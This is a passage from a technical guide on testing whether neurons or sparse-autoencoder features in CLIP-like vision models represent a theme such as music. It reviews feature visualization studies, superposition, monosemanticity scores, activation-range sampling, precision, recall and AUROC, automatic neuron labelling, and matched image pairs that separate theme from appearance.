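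*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski et al., 2020) tested how useful synthetic images are to people in practice. Participants saw either synthetic images or top-activating photographs for a unit, then chose which of two new images would activate it more. Those shown synthetic images were right 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Those shown photographs were more accurate, faster and more confident. Photographs worked better across most layers and for both experts and lay people.

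The difference almost disappeared in a harder task. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021), 323 online workers and two of the researchers saw two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a unit of Inception-V1. Each copy had a square covering a different region, placed to lower the activation as much as possible in one copy and as little as possible in the other. Participants had to pick the copy that still activated the unit more. Online workers were right 67% of the time with synthetic reference images, 66% to 67% with photographs or other kinds of reference image, and 60% with no reference images. People could beat chance without reference images, perhaps by assuming that covering the main object matters most.

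This second task is closer to the judgements a tester of the music unit must make, such as whether covering the turntables in a photograph of a nightclub would lower the activation more than covering the coloured lights. Synthetic images improved such judgements by only seven percentage points over having no reference images. Both experiments used convolutional networks, and neither measured performance on themes.

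Newer models may not be easier to interpret. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) reports that, in tests of nine vision models with human judges, larger models and larger training sets did not improve interpretability. The most recent models appeared even less interpretable than older ones.

Geirhos and colleagues recommend using synthetic images for exploration but not to confirm a hypothesis, and always alongside photographs. Ghiasi and colleagues used both. Their disco ball is a good reason to test whether the unit responds to superficial cues such as mirrored surfaces and points of light, but it adds little evidence that the unit responds to music.

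### Why a concept may have no neuron of its own

A search through individual neurons can also fail because the concept is spread across many of them, as San Francisco seems to be in CLIP. OpenAI's researchers could readily interpret most of the neurons they studied in one of the convolutional versions, but they found no neuron for the city. The neurons that contributed to recognising it did not seem to divide neatly into units for ideas such as "California" and "city". According to *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, CLIP also represents the vast majority of the people it recognises by combinations of neurons, with no specific neuron for each.

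A small example shows how a layer can carry more concepts than it has neurons. Suppose that two neurons, whose activations can be negative, carry three concepts as directions 120 degrees apart:

| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Beach | 0.97 | −0.26 |
| Dog | −0.26 | 0.97 |
| Music | −0.71 | −0.71 |

Neuron 1 responds most to beaches and neuron 2 to dogs. Neither responds most to music, and ranking photographs by either neuron's activation would put the musical ones at the bottom. Music can still be detected from the two neurons together. A musical photograph of strength 2 produces the activations (−1.41, −1.41), whose dot product with the music direction is 2. For a beach or dog photograph of the same strength, the dot product is −1. Replacing negative dot products with zero leaves a signal that is active only for music.

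The arrangement works as long as few concepts are present at once. In a photograph of a concert on a beach, with music and beach both at strength 2, the two signals interfere and each falls to 1. If the photograph also contains a dog at the same strength, the three directions cancel and both neurons' activations are zero. A network can use overlapping directions if most images involve only a few of the concepts it represents. Researchers call this idea superposition, and it is a common explanation for polysemantic neurons.

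### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

In the example, we know the three directions because we chose them. A sparse autoencoder tries to learn such directions from a model's activations without being told any concepts. For an activation vector $x$, it computes the activation $z_k$ of each of its $m$ features, and then uses them to reconstruct $x$:

$$z_k = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(e_k \cdot (x - b)\big), \qquad \hat{x} = b + \sum_{k=1}^{m} z_k f_k$$

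The vector $e_k$ determines which activations make feature $k$ active, the vector $f_k$ is the direction that the feature contributes to the reconstruction, and $b$ is a shared offset. Training adjusts all of these, while CLIP itself stays fixed, to reduce the loss

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{k=1}^{m} z_k$$

The squared term penalises errors in the reconstruction. The other term penalises activity, so the autoencoder does best when it reconstructs each image from a few features. In the example above, three features, one along each direction, would perfectly reconstruct any photograph of a single concept using only one feature.

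Several variants replace the penalty with a fixed limit on the number of active features. A TopK autoencoder keeps the $K$ largest feature activations for each image and sets the rest to zero, and a BatchTopK autoencoder applies the limit on average over a batch. A Matryoshka autoencoder arranges its features in nested groups and is trained to reconstruct the activations from each group separately. This tends to put the most general features in the smallest group.

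After training the autoencoder, a research team runs a collection of images through CLIP and records $z_k$ for each one. The team can then treat the sparse feature like a neuron, ranking the images by $z_k$ and looking for what the top ones have in common. It can later remove the direction $f_k$ from CLIP's activations to test whether the model uses the feature.

An autoencoder may not learn a feature that matches music exactly. It may split the concept into separate features for guitars, concerts and records. It may learn a general music feature that doesn't activate on violins because a more specific violin feature activates instead, a failure known as absorption. Or it may combine music and something that often accompanies it, such as nightlife, in a single feature.

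### How well sparse features isolate concepts

Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, trained autoencoders on a large version of CLIP, using ImageNet images. To find out whether a feature responds to one kind of thing, they devised a monosemanticity score. They rescale the feature's activation on each image to a weight $a_n$ between 0 and 1, use a separate image encoder (usually DINOv2) to compute the cosine similarity $s_{nm}$ of each pair of images, and take a weighted average:

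$$\mathrm{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n \neq m} a_n a_m s_{nm}}{\sum_{n \neq m} a_n a_m}$$

The score is high when the images that activate the feature look alike to the separate encoder. (The formula printed in the paper divides by the number of pairs instead, but a feature that is silent on most images could then never approach the top reported score of 1.00, so the calculation must have used the total weight.)

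The score agrees fairly well with human judgement. In 1,000 questions, Pach and colleagues showed people the top 16 images for each of two units and asked which set looked "more similar and focused on the same thing". The majority chose the unit with the higher score 79% of the time. Agreement ranged from about 56% when the two scores were nearly equal to over 90% when they were far apart.

These are the scores for Matryoshka autoencoders at CLIP's output, where each column gives the number of features relative to the number of original coordinates:

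| | No autoencoder | Same number | 4 times | 16 times | 64 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best unit | 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Average unit | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.13 |

The best features improve greatly, but the average feature is still far from responding to only one kind of thing. A score of 1.00 means that the separate encoder gives the activating images nearly identical embeddings, so the best features in a very wide autoencoder may be extremely narrow.

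The comparison with the original coordinates provides little evidence about the neurons that Ghiasi and colleagues searched, because Pach and colleagues took their coordinates from the stream and the joint space, not from inside the feed-forward steps. In the joint space, CLIP compares vectors only by their angles, so single coordinates there are as arbitrary as those of queries and keys. Such coordinates also tend to be moderately active on most images, which pulls their scores towards the average similarity of all pairs. The first column therefore doesn't show that sparse features are 80 times better than feed-forward neurons.

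The score has a more serious problem for a thematic concept, because it is higher when a feature's images look alike. Suppose a perfect music feature responds equally to five kinds of thing, in equal numbers, and that two images have a similarity of 0.7 if they show the same kind and 0.05 if they don't. Its score would be about $0.2 \times 0.7 + 0.8 \times 0.05 = 0.18$. A feature for boomboxes alone would score 0.7. Pach and colleagues' results on photographs of animals, plants and other organisms show the same tendency, with the average score rising from 0.06 in the most general group of a Matryoshka autoencoder to 0.24 in the most specific. A tester who kept only the high-scoring features would probably discard a music feature before examining it.

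In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), Klotz, Dantas and colleagues compared sparse features with labels people had given to images. They trained autoencoders on CLIP and DINOv2 using two datasets. One contains birds labelled with 312 attributes, such as bill shape and breast pattern, and the other contains everyday scenes labelled with 80 kinds of object. For each label, they looked for the feature that was active on most images with the label and few without it. They also tried combinations of up to three features, counting a combination as active if any of its features was.

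Combinations of features matched the labels better than single features did, which suggests that autoencoders often split a concept across several features. When Klotz and colleagues allowed up to 20 features per bird attribute, half of the attributes needed no more than five. Even the combinations did much worse than linear probes trained with labels on the original activations. CLIP therefore carries information about these concepts that the sparse features do not isolate. If an autoencoder had no music feature, that would not show that CLIP lacks the concept.

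Klotz and colleagues also ran the scoring methods on an untrained autoencoder and on random activations. The average monosemanticity score barely changed, so a good average isn't evidence that training has found anything. Their own matching score fell clearly, but an untrained autoencoder still scored higher the more features it had, because having more features makes accidental matches more likely. They corrected for this by subtracting the untrained score.

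A feature that matches a concept's labels well may be responding to something that accompanies the concept. Klotz and colleagues tested for this by using an image generator to change one attribute of a bird or remove one kind of object from a scene, then checking whether the matched features responded. In several autoencoder designs, adding features beyond a moderate number improved the match with labels but worsened the response to these edits, so features in the larger autoencoders more often tracked something other than the labelled property.

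One example from Klotz and colleagues resembles the music case. The four top images for the feature that best matched the label "sports ball" all related to tennis, but one had neither a visible ball nor the label. They count this as an error because the feature had merged the ball with its setting. Someone looking for thematic concepts might call it a tennis feature, but it could equally be responding to the look of a tennis court. Controlled images are needed to tell which explanation is right.

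The training images matter too. For the rare attribute "purple underparts", none of the four top images matched the label, which Klotz and colleagues attributed to the lack of examples. ImageNet has plenty of instruments but no classes for sheet music or dancing, so an autoencoder trained on it might learn features for instruments but not a broader one for music. A tester should train the autoencoder on images of many kinds of musical scene.

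Nobody has measured how well sparse autoencoders isolate a theme such as music. The labels in these evaluations describe objects and visible attributes, and newer work has a similar focus. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) tests another score on features from CLIP, DINOv3 and BLIP2, and deletes features to see whether they matter, but it uses a small version of ImageNet, with its usual object categories.

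### Choosing a candidate without fooling oneself

A tester who already has a concept in mind can search for it by computer instead of browsing thousands of rows of images. Given a set of musical and non-musical photographs, the computer can rank every neuron and sparse feature by how well it separates the two groups. But with so many units to choose from, the top-ranked one will seem to separate the groups well even if none has anything to do with music.

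Suppose the set has 50 musical and 50 non-musical photographs. The tester pairs each musical photograph with each non-musical one, and a unit's score is the percentage of these 2,500 pairs in which it responds more to the musical photograph. An irrelevant unit should score about 50%, with a standard deviation of nearly 6 percentage points. If 36,864 irrelevant units behaved independently, the best would score roughly 74%, about four standard deviations above the average. On new photographs, the same unit should score about 50%.

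The tester should choose the unit using one set of photographs and report its performance only on another. The sets should come from different sources, because photographs from the same concerts would share lighting and backgrounds. If several units do well in the search, the tester should keep them all as candidates, because no single feature will fully represent a concept that the model has split among several.

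## Measuring what the unit responds to across its whole range

A unit's top-activating images can all show one subject even though the unit misses most images of that subject and responds to thousands of other things. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, found such a unit in AlexNet, an early convolutional network trained on ImageNet's class labels. Of the 60 images that activated it most, 59 showed monarch butterflies. By an earlier study's criterion, a unit was an object detector if more than 75% of its top 60 images shared a subject, which this unit easily meets. But the full set of 721,536 images included 1,241 monarchs. The other 1,182 fell outside the top 60, and 72 of them did not activate the unit at all.

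Lowering the threshold includes more monarchs but adds far more images of other things. Gale and colleagues looked for the threshold that maximised the share of monarchs above it plus the share of other images below it. More than 99% of the images above that threshold were not monarchs. Fewer than two in a thousand of all the images were monarchs, so even a modest fraction of the rest outnumbered them. They concluded that the unit responds to some unidentified feature that is more common in pictures of monarchs than in others.

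The music unit could be similar, and the published photographs from its top ten can't rule this out.

### Sampling images at every level of activation

The remedy is to examine images from the unit's whole range. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* gives the model case. Goh and his co-authors worked mainly on RN50x4, one of the convolutional versions of CLIP, and studied three of its neurons in this way:

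1. They divided the range between a neuron's lowest and highest activations into equal intervals, and drew the same number of images from each. The images came from a validation set with the same distribution as CLIP's training data. Strong activations are so rare that filling the most extreme intervals meant checking millions of images.
2. A labeller sorted the images into categories without seeing how strongly each one had activated the neuron. The neuron's suspected subject guided the choice of categories.
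3. For each interval, they plotted the share of images in each category.

Hiding the activation matters because many images are ambiguous. Someone who knows that a photograph of a bar strongly activated "the music neuron" will look for signs of music, such as a jukebox in the corner, and may well count the photograph as related to music because of them.

Goh and colleagues expressed activations in standard deviations from zero, and some exceeded 30. Such values would be practically impossible in a normal distribution, but neuron activations become rarer roughly exponentially as they grow, which is much slower than in a normal distribution.

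They also recorded negative values before ReLU replaced them with zero. In a vision transformer, the equivalent is $w_k \cdot x + b_k$ before GELU, which shrinks negative values to near zero. Negative values show what counts as evidence against the neuron's subject, but later layers receive little or none of that information.

### Three neurons examined closely

The team labelled about 650 images for a neuron that responds to Donald Trump. Of the images that activated it above 30 standard deviations, more than 90% related to him. These included photographs, caricatures, effigies and political messages such as the slogan on his supporters' hats. The neuron responded more weakly to people who had worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon.

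To compare people, Goh and colleagues searched the web for pictures of 11 public figures "giving a speech at a microphone" and took the unit's median activation for each figure. Since everyone was giving a speech, microphones and podiums are unlikely to explain the differences. The activation roughly followed how closely the public associates each figure with Trump.

The strongest negative activations came from images of video games, civil rights activists, rainbow flags and musicians such as Eminem. Only four of the labelled images concerned black or gay rights, which was too few to be reliable, so the team searched for each of those topics and took the first ten results without checking their activations beforehand. These images produced activations roughly three to six standard deviations below zero. A tester who notices an unexpected pattern in a music unit can do the same, using the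 labelled images to form a hypothesis and new images to test it.

A second neuron responds to mental illness. Words such as "depression", "anxiety" and "therapy" activate it strongly, while drugs and sad or stressed faces activate it less. Its strongest negative activations come from exercise, sports and music events. A photograph of a concert therefore affects this neuron, even though it is not a music neuron.

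The third case, which Goh and colleagues call the East Africa neuron, is the most instructive for a tester. The team labelled more than 400 images for it. Those that activated it strongly showed flags, country names, maps and other national associations, including television networks and phone companies. At middling activations, which are far more common, the neuron responded mostly to ethnicity. The team suggested that a flag is strong evidence of a region but appears in few photographs, whereas any photograph of a person gives only weak evidence. The neuron's name may be imprecise, because the country name that activates it most is Ghana, which is in West Africa.

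A music unit's responses could change in the same way. Instruments and performers might fill its top images, while dim rooms and coloured lights account for most of its moderate activations. Most of the unit's activations would then be responses to a surface cue, but someone who looked only at its top ten images would not see this.

According to the paper's note on contributions, one author, Nick Cammarata, made these plots and labelled more than 1,500 images for them. He couldn't see the activations while labelling, so they couldn't bias his choices, but readers can't tell how often another person would have chosen a different category. The boundaries of "music" are less clear than those of "related to Donald Trump", so at least two people should label each image in a test for music, and the tester should report how often they agree.

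### What a survey of CLIP's neurons found

To estimate how common interpretable neurons are, Goh and colleagues examined a sample of 50 neurons from the last convolutional layer. They judged 38 interpretable (76%, with a 95% confidence interval of 64% to 88%). Another nine (18%) were polysemantic, though each of the things they responded to was recognisable, and the researchers could not interpret the remaining three (6%). They made the judgements themselves and report no comparison with another kind of model, so the survey does not show that CLIP is unusual. The sampled neurons also come from a different architecture and a later stage of processing than the feed-forward neurons that Ghiasi and colleagues searched.

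The number of neurons counted as a given type depends heavily on how the type is defined. Goh and colleagues ran RN50x4 on pictures of English words and found 64 neurons, or 2.5% of the layer, whose five most activating words were all geographic. This test missed neurons that respond to words indirectly linked to a place, such as "hockey" for Canada. Allowing for these, they estimated that about 4% of the neurons are region neurons under a conservative definition and perhaps 8% under a liberal one. Comparisons of thematic neuron counts between two models should therefore use a definition chosen before looking at either model.

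Some of the polysemantic neurons responded to oddly connected subjects. One responded to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, and another to actors and velociraptors. In these neurons, which Goh and colleagues call "conjoined", the subjects overlap superficially in one respect, such as how their names look in print, but the neuron responds more broadly to each subject. The researchers suggest the overlap may be left over from early in training, when the model couldn't yet tell the subjects apart. It could also be a coincidence, since each subject has many aspects that might match.

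Many musical words have more than one meaning, which could produce a conjoined neuron. A "rock" neuron might respond to electric guitars and boulders, and a "bass" neuron to double basses and fish. If the labeller's only categories are "musical" and "not musical", the labels won't distinguish the boulders and fish from other non-musical images. The labeller should therefore also sort the non-musical images by subject, and put pictures containing musical words in a separate category.

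A neuron that responds to two subjects may be detecting a visible feature they share. Goh and colleagues describe a neuron in an older network that responded to cars and to cats' heads. The resemblance between cats' eyes and headlights could have explained this, but the neuron's feature visualization contained a complete cat's head with whiskers as well as the chrome and corners of a car, so they concluded that it detected the two separately.

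The survey also found a neuron related to music, which the team labelled "string instruments". The team trained a linear classifier to recognise ImageNet classes from about three neurons per class, and the correct class was among its five highest-ranked classes 56.4% of the time. In this classifier, the neuron provided evidence for acoustic guitars, electric guitars, violins, cellos, banjos and plectrums. It is a category neuron, so parts that the instruments share could explain most of its behaviour.

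A neuron for a narrower concept, such as guitars, could affect how a broader music neuron behaves. Among CLIP's region neurons, a general neuron often stays inactive when a more specific one applies. For example, the United States neuron generally does not respond to the names of American cities, while the West Coast neuron does respond to places in its area. This resembles absorption in sparse autoencoders. A general music neuron might likewise fail to respond to photographs of guitars. Which neurons form also varies between versions of CLIP. All the versions examined had an Australia neuron, but some had no United Kingdom neuron, so a music neuron in one version may have no counterpart in another.

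Some neurons also respond weakly to associated things, as a morning neuron does to breakfast and a Barack Obama neuron to Michelle Obama. Goh and colleagues preferred the label "topic feature" to "concept neuron", and these responses fit it. The label affects what a tester counts as an error. A weak response to a band's tour bus is normal for a topic feature, but wrong for a unit that is supposed to represent the concept of music.

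### Precision, recall and AUROC

Suppose, as an invented example, that a tester runs 10,000 images through CLIP, that 300 of them are musical, and that the unit's activations are distributed like this:

| Standard deviations from zero | Images | Share musical | Musical images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10 | 50 | 100% | 50 |
| 5 to 10 | 150 | 67% | 100 |
| 2 to 5 | 800 | 10% | 80 |
| Below 2 | 9,000 | 0.8% | 70 |

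Say that the unit "fires" when its activation is above 5. It then fires on 200 images, of which 150 are musical. Its precision is the share of images it fires on that are musical, and its recall is the share of musical images it fires on:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{150}{200} = 0.75, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{150}{300} = 0.5$$

A plot like those of Goh and colleagues displays the third column, the precision at each level. It shows little about recall, as they point out. A labeller who examined 50 images from the lowest band would most likely find no musical ones, although the band contains almost a quarter of all the musical images. If the labeller found none, the true share could still be nearly 6%, or over 500 images.

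Pooling the labelled images makes matters worse. If the tester labelled 50 images from each band and combined them, about 89 would be musical, and 83 of those would be above the threshold. Recall would appear to be 94%. To correct for this, the tester has to weight each band by the number of images it really contains:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\sum_{b\ \text{above}} n_b\, q_b}{\sum_{\text{all } b} n_b\, q_b}$$

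where $n_b$ is the number of images in band $b$ and $q_b$ is the share of the labelled ones that are musical. This still depends on a poor estimate for the lowest band. It is better to collect musical images separately and record their activations, as Goh and colleagues did with photographs of public figures. They warn that such a collection may be unrepresentative. A search for "music" will probably return the most stereotyped pictures of it.

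A unit that detects only guitars shows why recall matters. If 60 of the 300 musical images contain guitars and the unit fires on exactly those, its precision is 1.0 and its recall is 0.2. If we measured only precision, we would rank it above the first unit as a music detector.

Recall should also be reported for each kind of image, because a single figure can conceal an uneven response. Suppose the 300 musical images are 60 each of guitars, other instruments, sound equipment, people dancing and sheet music. The first unit's 150 hits could be 30 of each kind, or they could be all the guitars, all the other instruments and half the sound equipment, with no dancers or sheet music. Recall is 0.5 in both cases, but only the even spread suggests a theme. A pool of object detectors would produce the uneven one. If the unit responds to no images of one kind, the tester should check whether a more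 specific unit responds to them before treating the gap as evidence against a general music unit.

Precision depends on how common musical images are in the collection. Let $\pi$ be their share, $r$ the recall, and $f$ the false-alarm rate, meaning the share of non-musical images on which the unit fires. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

The first unit fires on 50 of the 9,700 non-musical images, a false-alarm rate of about 0.5%. If that rate were 5%, the unit would fire on 485 of them, and its precision would fall to 150 out of 635, or 24%. A balanced test with 300 musical and 300 non-musical images would not show this drop, because the same 5% rate would produce only 15 false alarms and a precision of 91%.

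AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) avoids having to choose a threshold. It is the pairwise score from the search for candidates: the share of pairs in which the musical image activates the unit more than the non-musical one, with ties counting as half. When all we know is whether the unit fires, it equals $(1 + r - f)/2$. The table compares it with precision, recall and F1, a combined score equal to twice their product divided by their sum:

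| Invented unit | Fires on | Musical | Precision | Recall | F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First unit | 200 | 150 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| First unit with 5% false alarms | 635 | 150 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| Guitar detector | 60 | 60 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

Raising the false-alarm rate to 5% turns most of the unit's responses into errors but barely changes its AUROC. AUROC is useful for comparing units on the same images, but when musical images are rare, it is a poor guide to how likely a response from the unit is to be correct.

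Gale and colleagues acknowledge that how high precision and recall must be for a unit to count as a detector is partly a question of terminology. One standard they consider reasonable is that, at some threshold, a detector should have more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms. That requires recall and precision both above 0.5, and the first unit falls narrowly short at this threshold. They found no hidden unit in AlexNet that they would call an object detector. The best unit picked out 8% of one class before its first false alarm.

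Every score that depends on a threshold also discards the differences between activations above it. Klotz and colleagues counted a sparse feature as active at any value above zero because they consider a feature badly separated if its meaning changes with its strength. Penalizing such features is defensible, but the score alone would not reveal the kind of change seen in the East Africa neuron, so a tester also needs the plot.

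### Automatic labels

Labelling hundreds of images by hand is feasible for a few candidate neurons but not for every neuron in an image encoder, so several methods match neurons to concepts automatically. Network Dissection, which Feucht and Bau describe in their course notes, compares the parts of an image where a neuron is most active with the parts where a segmentation model finds an object. It can only find concepts on a fixed list. Its labels can also be misleading. Gale and colleagues found the 60 images that most activated the unit it ranked as the best bus detector in one ImageNet network, and none of them contained a bus.

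Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, used CLIP to choose from a much larger vocabulary, usually the 20,000 most common English words. Their method runs a collection of images through the network under study and finds the 100 that most activate a neuron. CLIP then estimates, for each image $x_i$ and word $t$, the probability $p(t \mid x_i)$ that the word is the best description. The neuron's label is the word with the highest score:

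$$\text{score}(t) = \sum_{i=1}^{100} \log\big[1 + w_i\,(p(t \mid x_i) - 1)\big] - \log p(t)$$

The weight $w_i$ falls from 0.998 for the top image to 0.97 for the hundredth. A word's score therefore drops by between 3.5 and 6.2 for each image it doesn't match at all, so a few bad matches can't rule the word out. The last term penalises words that describe the top images of many neurons in the layer.

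The method works well where the correct label is known. When choosing among the 1,000 ImageNet class names, it correctly labeled 95% of the output neurons of a convolutional network. For neurons in earlier layers, two evaluators compared the labels with each neuron's top ten images, and their average score indicated a good match for 65.5% of neurons. In a larger online study, the labels received an average rating of 3.57 out of 5. Random words received 2.61, which shows how readily people accept a label for a set of pictures.

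Oikarinen and Weng report that the method gave the label "underwater" to a neuron that probably responds to blue, and "zebra" to one that probably responds to stripes. Both labels name subjects that often appear with that colour or pattern. The method also labelled a neuron "music" in the first layer of one network, where neurons respond to simple patterns such as colours and stripes. Oikarinen and Weng thought this label was wrong, and human annotators couldn't find a clear subject for the neuron.

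The labels also describe only the strongest activations. Oikarinen and Weng sampled more widely and found that the labels matched images from the top 0.1% of activations quite well, but that many images from the top 1% and 5% were only slightly related to the labels. Labels for colours matched these wider samples better than labels for more complex subjects did.

### Checks that automatic labels often fail

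A good label should score higher than one that is too broad or too narrow. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tested whether 18 scoring methods meet this requirement. One test added random images to the set that a correct label covers, doubling its size, and the other randomly removed half of the original set. A sound scoring method should give the altered label a lower score in both tests.

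Checking whether a label fits the top images, perhaps the most common method, never detected the added images. The reason is easy to see with the music unit. If "music" fits all seven published photographs, so do "leisure" and "things found indoors", and nothing in the top images favours the narrower label. (Oikarinen and colleagues call this measure "recall", because they treat the label as a prediction of the neuron's activity. In the terms used here, it is precision.)

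AUROC has the opposite weakness. Suppose a perfect music unit responds more to each of 300 musical images than to any of the other 9,700, but half of the musical images lose their "music" labels. Half of the unit's hits now count as errors, so its precision drops from 1.0 to 0.5. Its AUROC drops only to 0.992, because the 150 unlabelled images are a tiny part of the non-musical group. The drop is even smaller for rarer concepts. This version of AUROC, which Oikarinen and colleagues call "inverse AUC", failed their test with removed labels.

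The measures that passed both tests were F1, intersection over union (the number of images with both the label and a response, divided by the number with either), correlation, cosine similarity and one version of the area under the precision–recall curve. Correlation did best at identifying the right label for neurons whose function was already known. Oikarinen and colleagues consider passing both tests necessary but not sufficient for a measure to be reliable.

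Evaluations of later methods, which use language models, can reintroduce the same problems. A 2023 method for explaining neurons in language models uses one model to predict a neuron's activations from a written explanation, then scores the explanation by the correlation between the predicted and real activations. But half of the text samples came from the neuron's strongest activations. When Oikarinen and colleagues sampled this way, correlation detected the overly broad labels only about 60% of the time, compared with almost 100% under uniform sampling. They think this explains why another team found that explanations with very high correlation scores had fairly low F1.

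Some newer systems test a label by generating images, which lets the tester request rare combinations. But the prompt doesn't fully describe the resulting image. For example, the prompt "a crowded bar" may produce an image that includes a guitarist. Oikarinen and colleagues found that these incomplete descriptions limit such systems to measures that favour overly narrow labels.

Using CLIP to label CLIP's own neurons is also a problem, because the neuron being labelled helps produce the score that decides whether an image counts as musical. Oikarinen and Weng tested their method on networks trained with class labels, so CLIP was at least a separate model. Suppose dark stages and spotlights activate a CLIP neuron, and CLIP therefore rates a photograph of a politician's speech as a likely match for "music". The label would fit the neuron's response to that photograph, but both would be wrong.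 Using a different version of CLIP reduces the direct dependence, but that version was trained on similar captions and may make the same mistake. A language model that receives images through an encoder trained like CLIP may also make it.

The problem extends to comparisons with vision-only models. Oikarinen and Weng labelled a vision transformer trained on ImageNet and were struck that its most interpretable neurons received labels for places, such as "kitchens" and "highways", although its training labels name objects. The network may have learned about places, or CLIP may have supplied the name of the place from the objects in it. CLIP can supply a name even when the subject is missing from the images. Using a collection without any dogs, the method named the correct breed for 46 of 118 dog-breed neurons. Automatic labels can help a tester find candidates, but people should label the images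 used to decide whether a unit in either model responds to music.

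## Choosing test images that rule out shared appearance

A unit that responds to coloured stage lights could score well on both precision and recall for music, because concert photographs are full of them. A tester can't tell from an ordinary collection of photographs that the unit is detecting lights rather than music, and so needs musical images that look nothing like a concert and non-musical images that resemble one.

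### Musical images and their look-alikes

The musical images should look as unlike each other as possible, so that no simple visible property runs through all of them. Each one also needs a non-musical partner with similar colours, layout and setting. A test set for music could start from pairs like these:

| Musical image | Non-musical partner | What they share |
|---|---|---|
| Band on a lit stage | Politician on a lit stage at a rally | Spotlights, dark background, crowd |
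| Singer at a microphone | Spokesperson at a press-conference microphone | Microphone, face, pose |
| Disco ball in a dark room | Silver lamp in a dark room | Round shape, bright highlights |
| Line drawing of a violin | Line drawing of an hourglass | Black lines, white paper, narrow waist |
| Sheet music without title or lyrics | Crochet chart without lettering | Rows of small black symbols |
| Conductor with raised baton, no instruments | Auctioneer with raised gavel | Dark suit, raised arm |
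| Hurdy-gurdy on a workbench | Wooden coffee mill on a workbench | Wood, a crank, the bench |

Different pairs of images test different rival explanations. A unit for stage lighting would respond equally to the band and the politician. A unit for sound equipment would respond to both microphones but not to the sheet music. A unit that pools instrument detectors would have no instrument to detect in the image of the conductor, and it may lack a detector for an instrument as rare as the hurdy-gurdy.

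Staged photographs allow an even closer match. A tester can photograph a kitchen counter in daylight with a saxophone on it, then replace the saxophone with a brass watering can and retake the picture. An image generator can make similar changes, but it may also alter other parts of the scene.

Images found by searching for musical words vary in several ways, only some of them useful. *Unveiling the Mystery of Visual Attributes of Concrete and Abstract Concepts* (Tater, Schulte im Walde and Frassinelli, 2024) identifies five common reasons why images of one concept differ: the word has several senses, the physical context varies, people picture the same idea differently, a film or television series has the word as its title, or the idea has no distinctive look. The test needs images that differ in context and in how people picture music. Images that show another sense of the word or a film's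 cast are mistakes to remove. When an idea has no distinctive look, people often write the word in the picture, and those images belong in a separate test of written words.

People may also disagree about which images are musical. For the dataset *AbsVis*, Tater, Frassinelli and Schulte im Walde (2025) showed each of 675 images to five people and asked each to name three abstract concepts it conveyed. Only about 10% of the concepts came from more than one person. In a second task, five raters judged how well 63 of the images represented particular concepts. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.19, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

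Raters should agree more if the question is narrower. The tester can give them a written definition of music, ask how strongly each image relates to it, and mix the musical images with their partners. Ding and colleagues checked their icons in a similar way, and raters gave the intended concepts an average relevance score of 3.86 out of 5, compared with 1.85 for randomly assigned concepts. The tester should exclude images from the main test if the raters disagree about them.

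### Separating the effects of theme and appearance

The pairs make it possible to vary theme and appearance independently. In this invented example, a unit's top-activating images are mostly dark scenes with bright highlights. The tester sorts the test images by whether they are musical and whether they look like those scenes. The band and the politician both look similar to them, while the sheet music and the crochet chart both look different. Two units give these mean activations:

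| Test images | Concept unit | Surface unit |
|---|---|---|
| Musical, similar-looking | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Musical, different-looking | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Other, similar-looking | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Other, different-looking | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The concept effect is the average difference between musical and other images when appearance stays the same. The appearance effect is the average difference between similar-looking and different-looking images when the theme stays the same. Writing M for musical, O for other, S for similar and D for different,

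$$C = \frac{(MS - OS) + (MD - OD)}{2}, \qquad A = \frac{(MS - MD) + (OS - OD)}{2}$$

For the concept unit, $C = (2.5 + 2.5)/2 = 2.5$ and $A = (1.0 + 1.0)/2 = 1.0$. For the surface unit, $C = (0.5 + 0.5)/2 = 0.5$ and $A = (3.0 + 3.0)/2 = 3.0$. The concept unit is somewhat sensitive to appearance, as many real units probably are, but the theme affects its response more.

Photographs collected without this control would make the two units look much more alike. If 80% of the musical photographs and 20% of the others were dark scenes with bright highlights, the concept unit's mean activation would be 3.8 for musical photographs and 0.7 for the rest, a difference of 3.1. The surface unit's means would be 3.4 and 1.1, a difference of 2.3. Anyone who tested only the surface unit could easily conclude from this large difference that it responded to music.

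The two effects can fail to show that a unit needs both theme and appearance. If a unit's activation is 4.0 for musical, similar-looking images and 0.5 for the other three groups, both effects are 1.75. The concept effect looks sizeable even though the unit responds no more to sheet music than to a crochet chart. The interaction, $(MS - OS) - (MD - OD)$, is 3.5 for this unit and zero for the two in the table. A report should therefore give all four means as well as the effects.

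As with recall, the tester should also report a separate mean for each kind of musical image, because an overall mean can hide a weak response to some kinds.

The number of pairs determines how small an effect the test can detect. If there are 25 pairs of similar-looking images and 25 pairs of different-looking ones, and the differences within pairs have a standard deviation of 2.0, the standard error of the concept effect is $2.0/\sqrt{50}$, or about 0.28. The concept unit's effect of 2.5 would be about nine standard errors from zero. The surface unit's effect of 0.5 would be less than two, so it could be chance. This calculation treats the pairs as independent, which they would not be if all fifty showed violins and hourglasses. That test would measure the unit's response to violins precisely but provide very little evidence about its response to music.

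### Measuring how alike two images look

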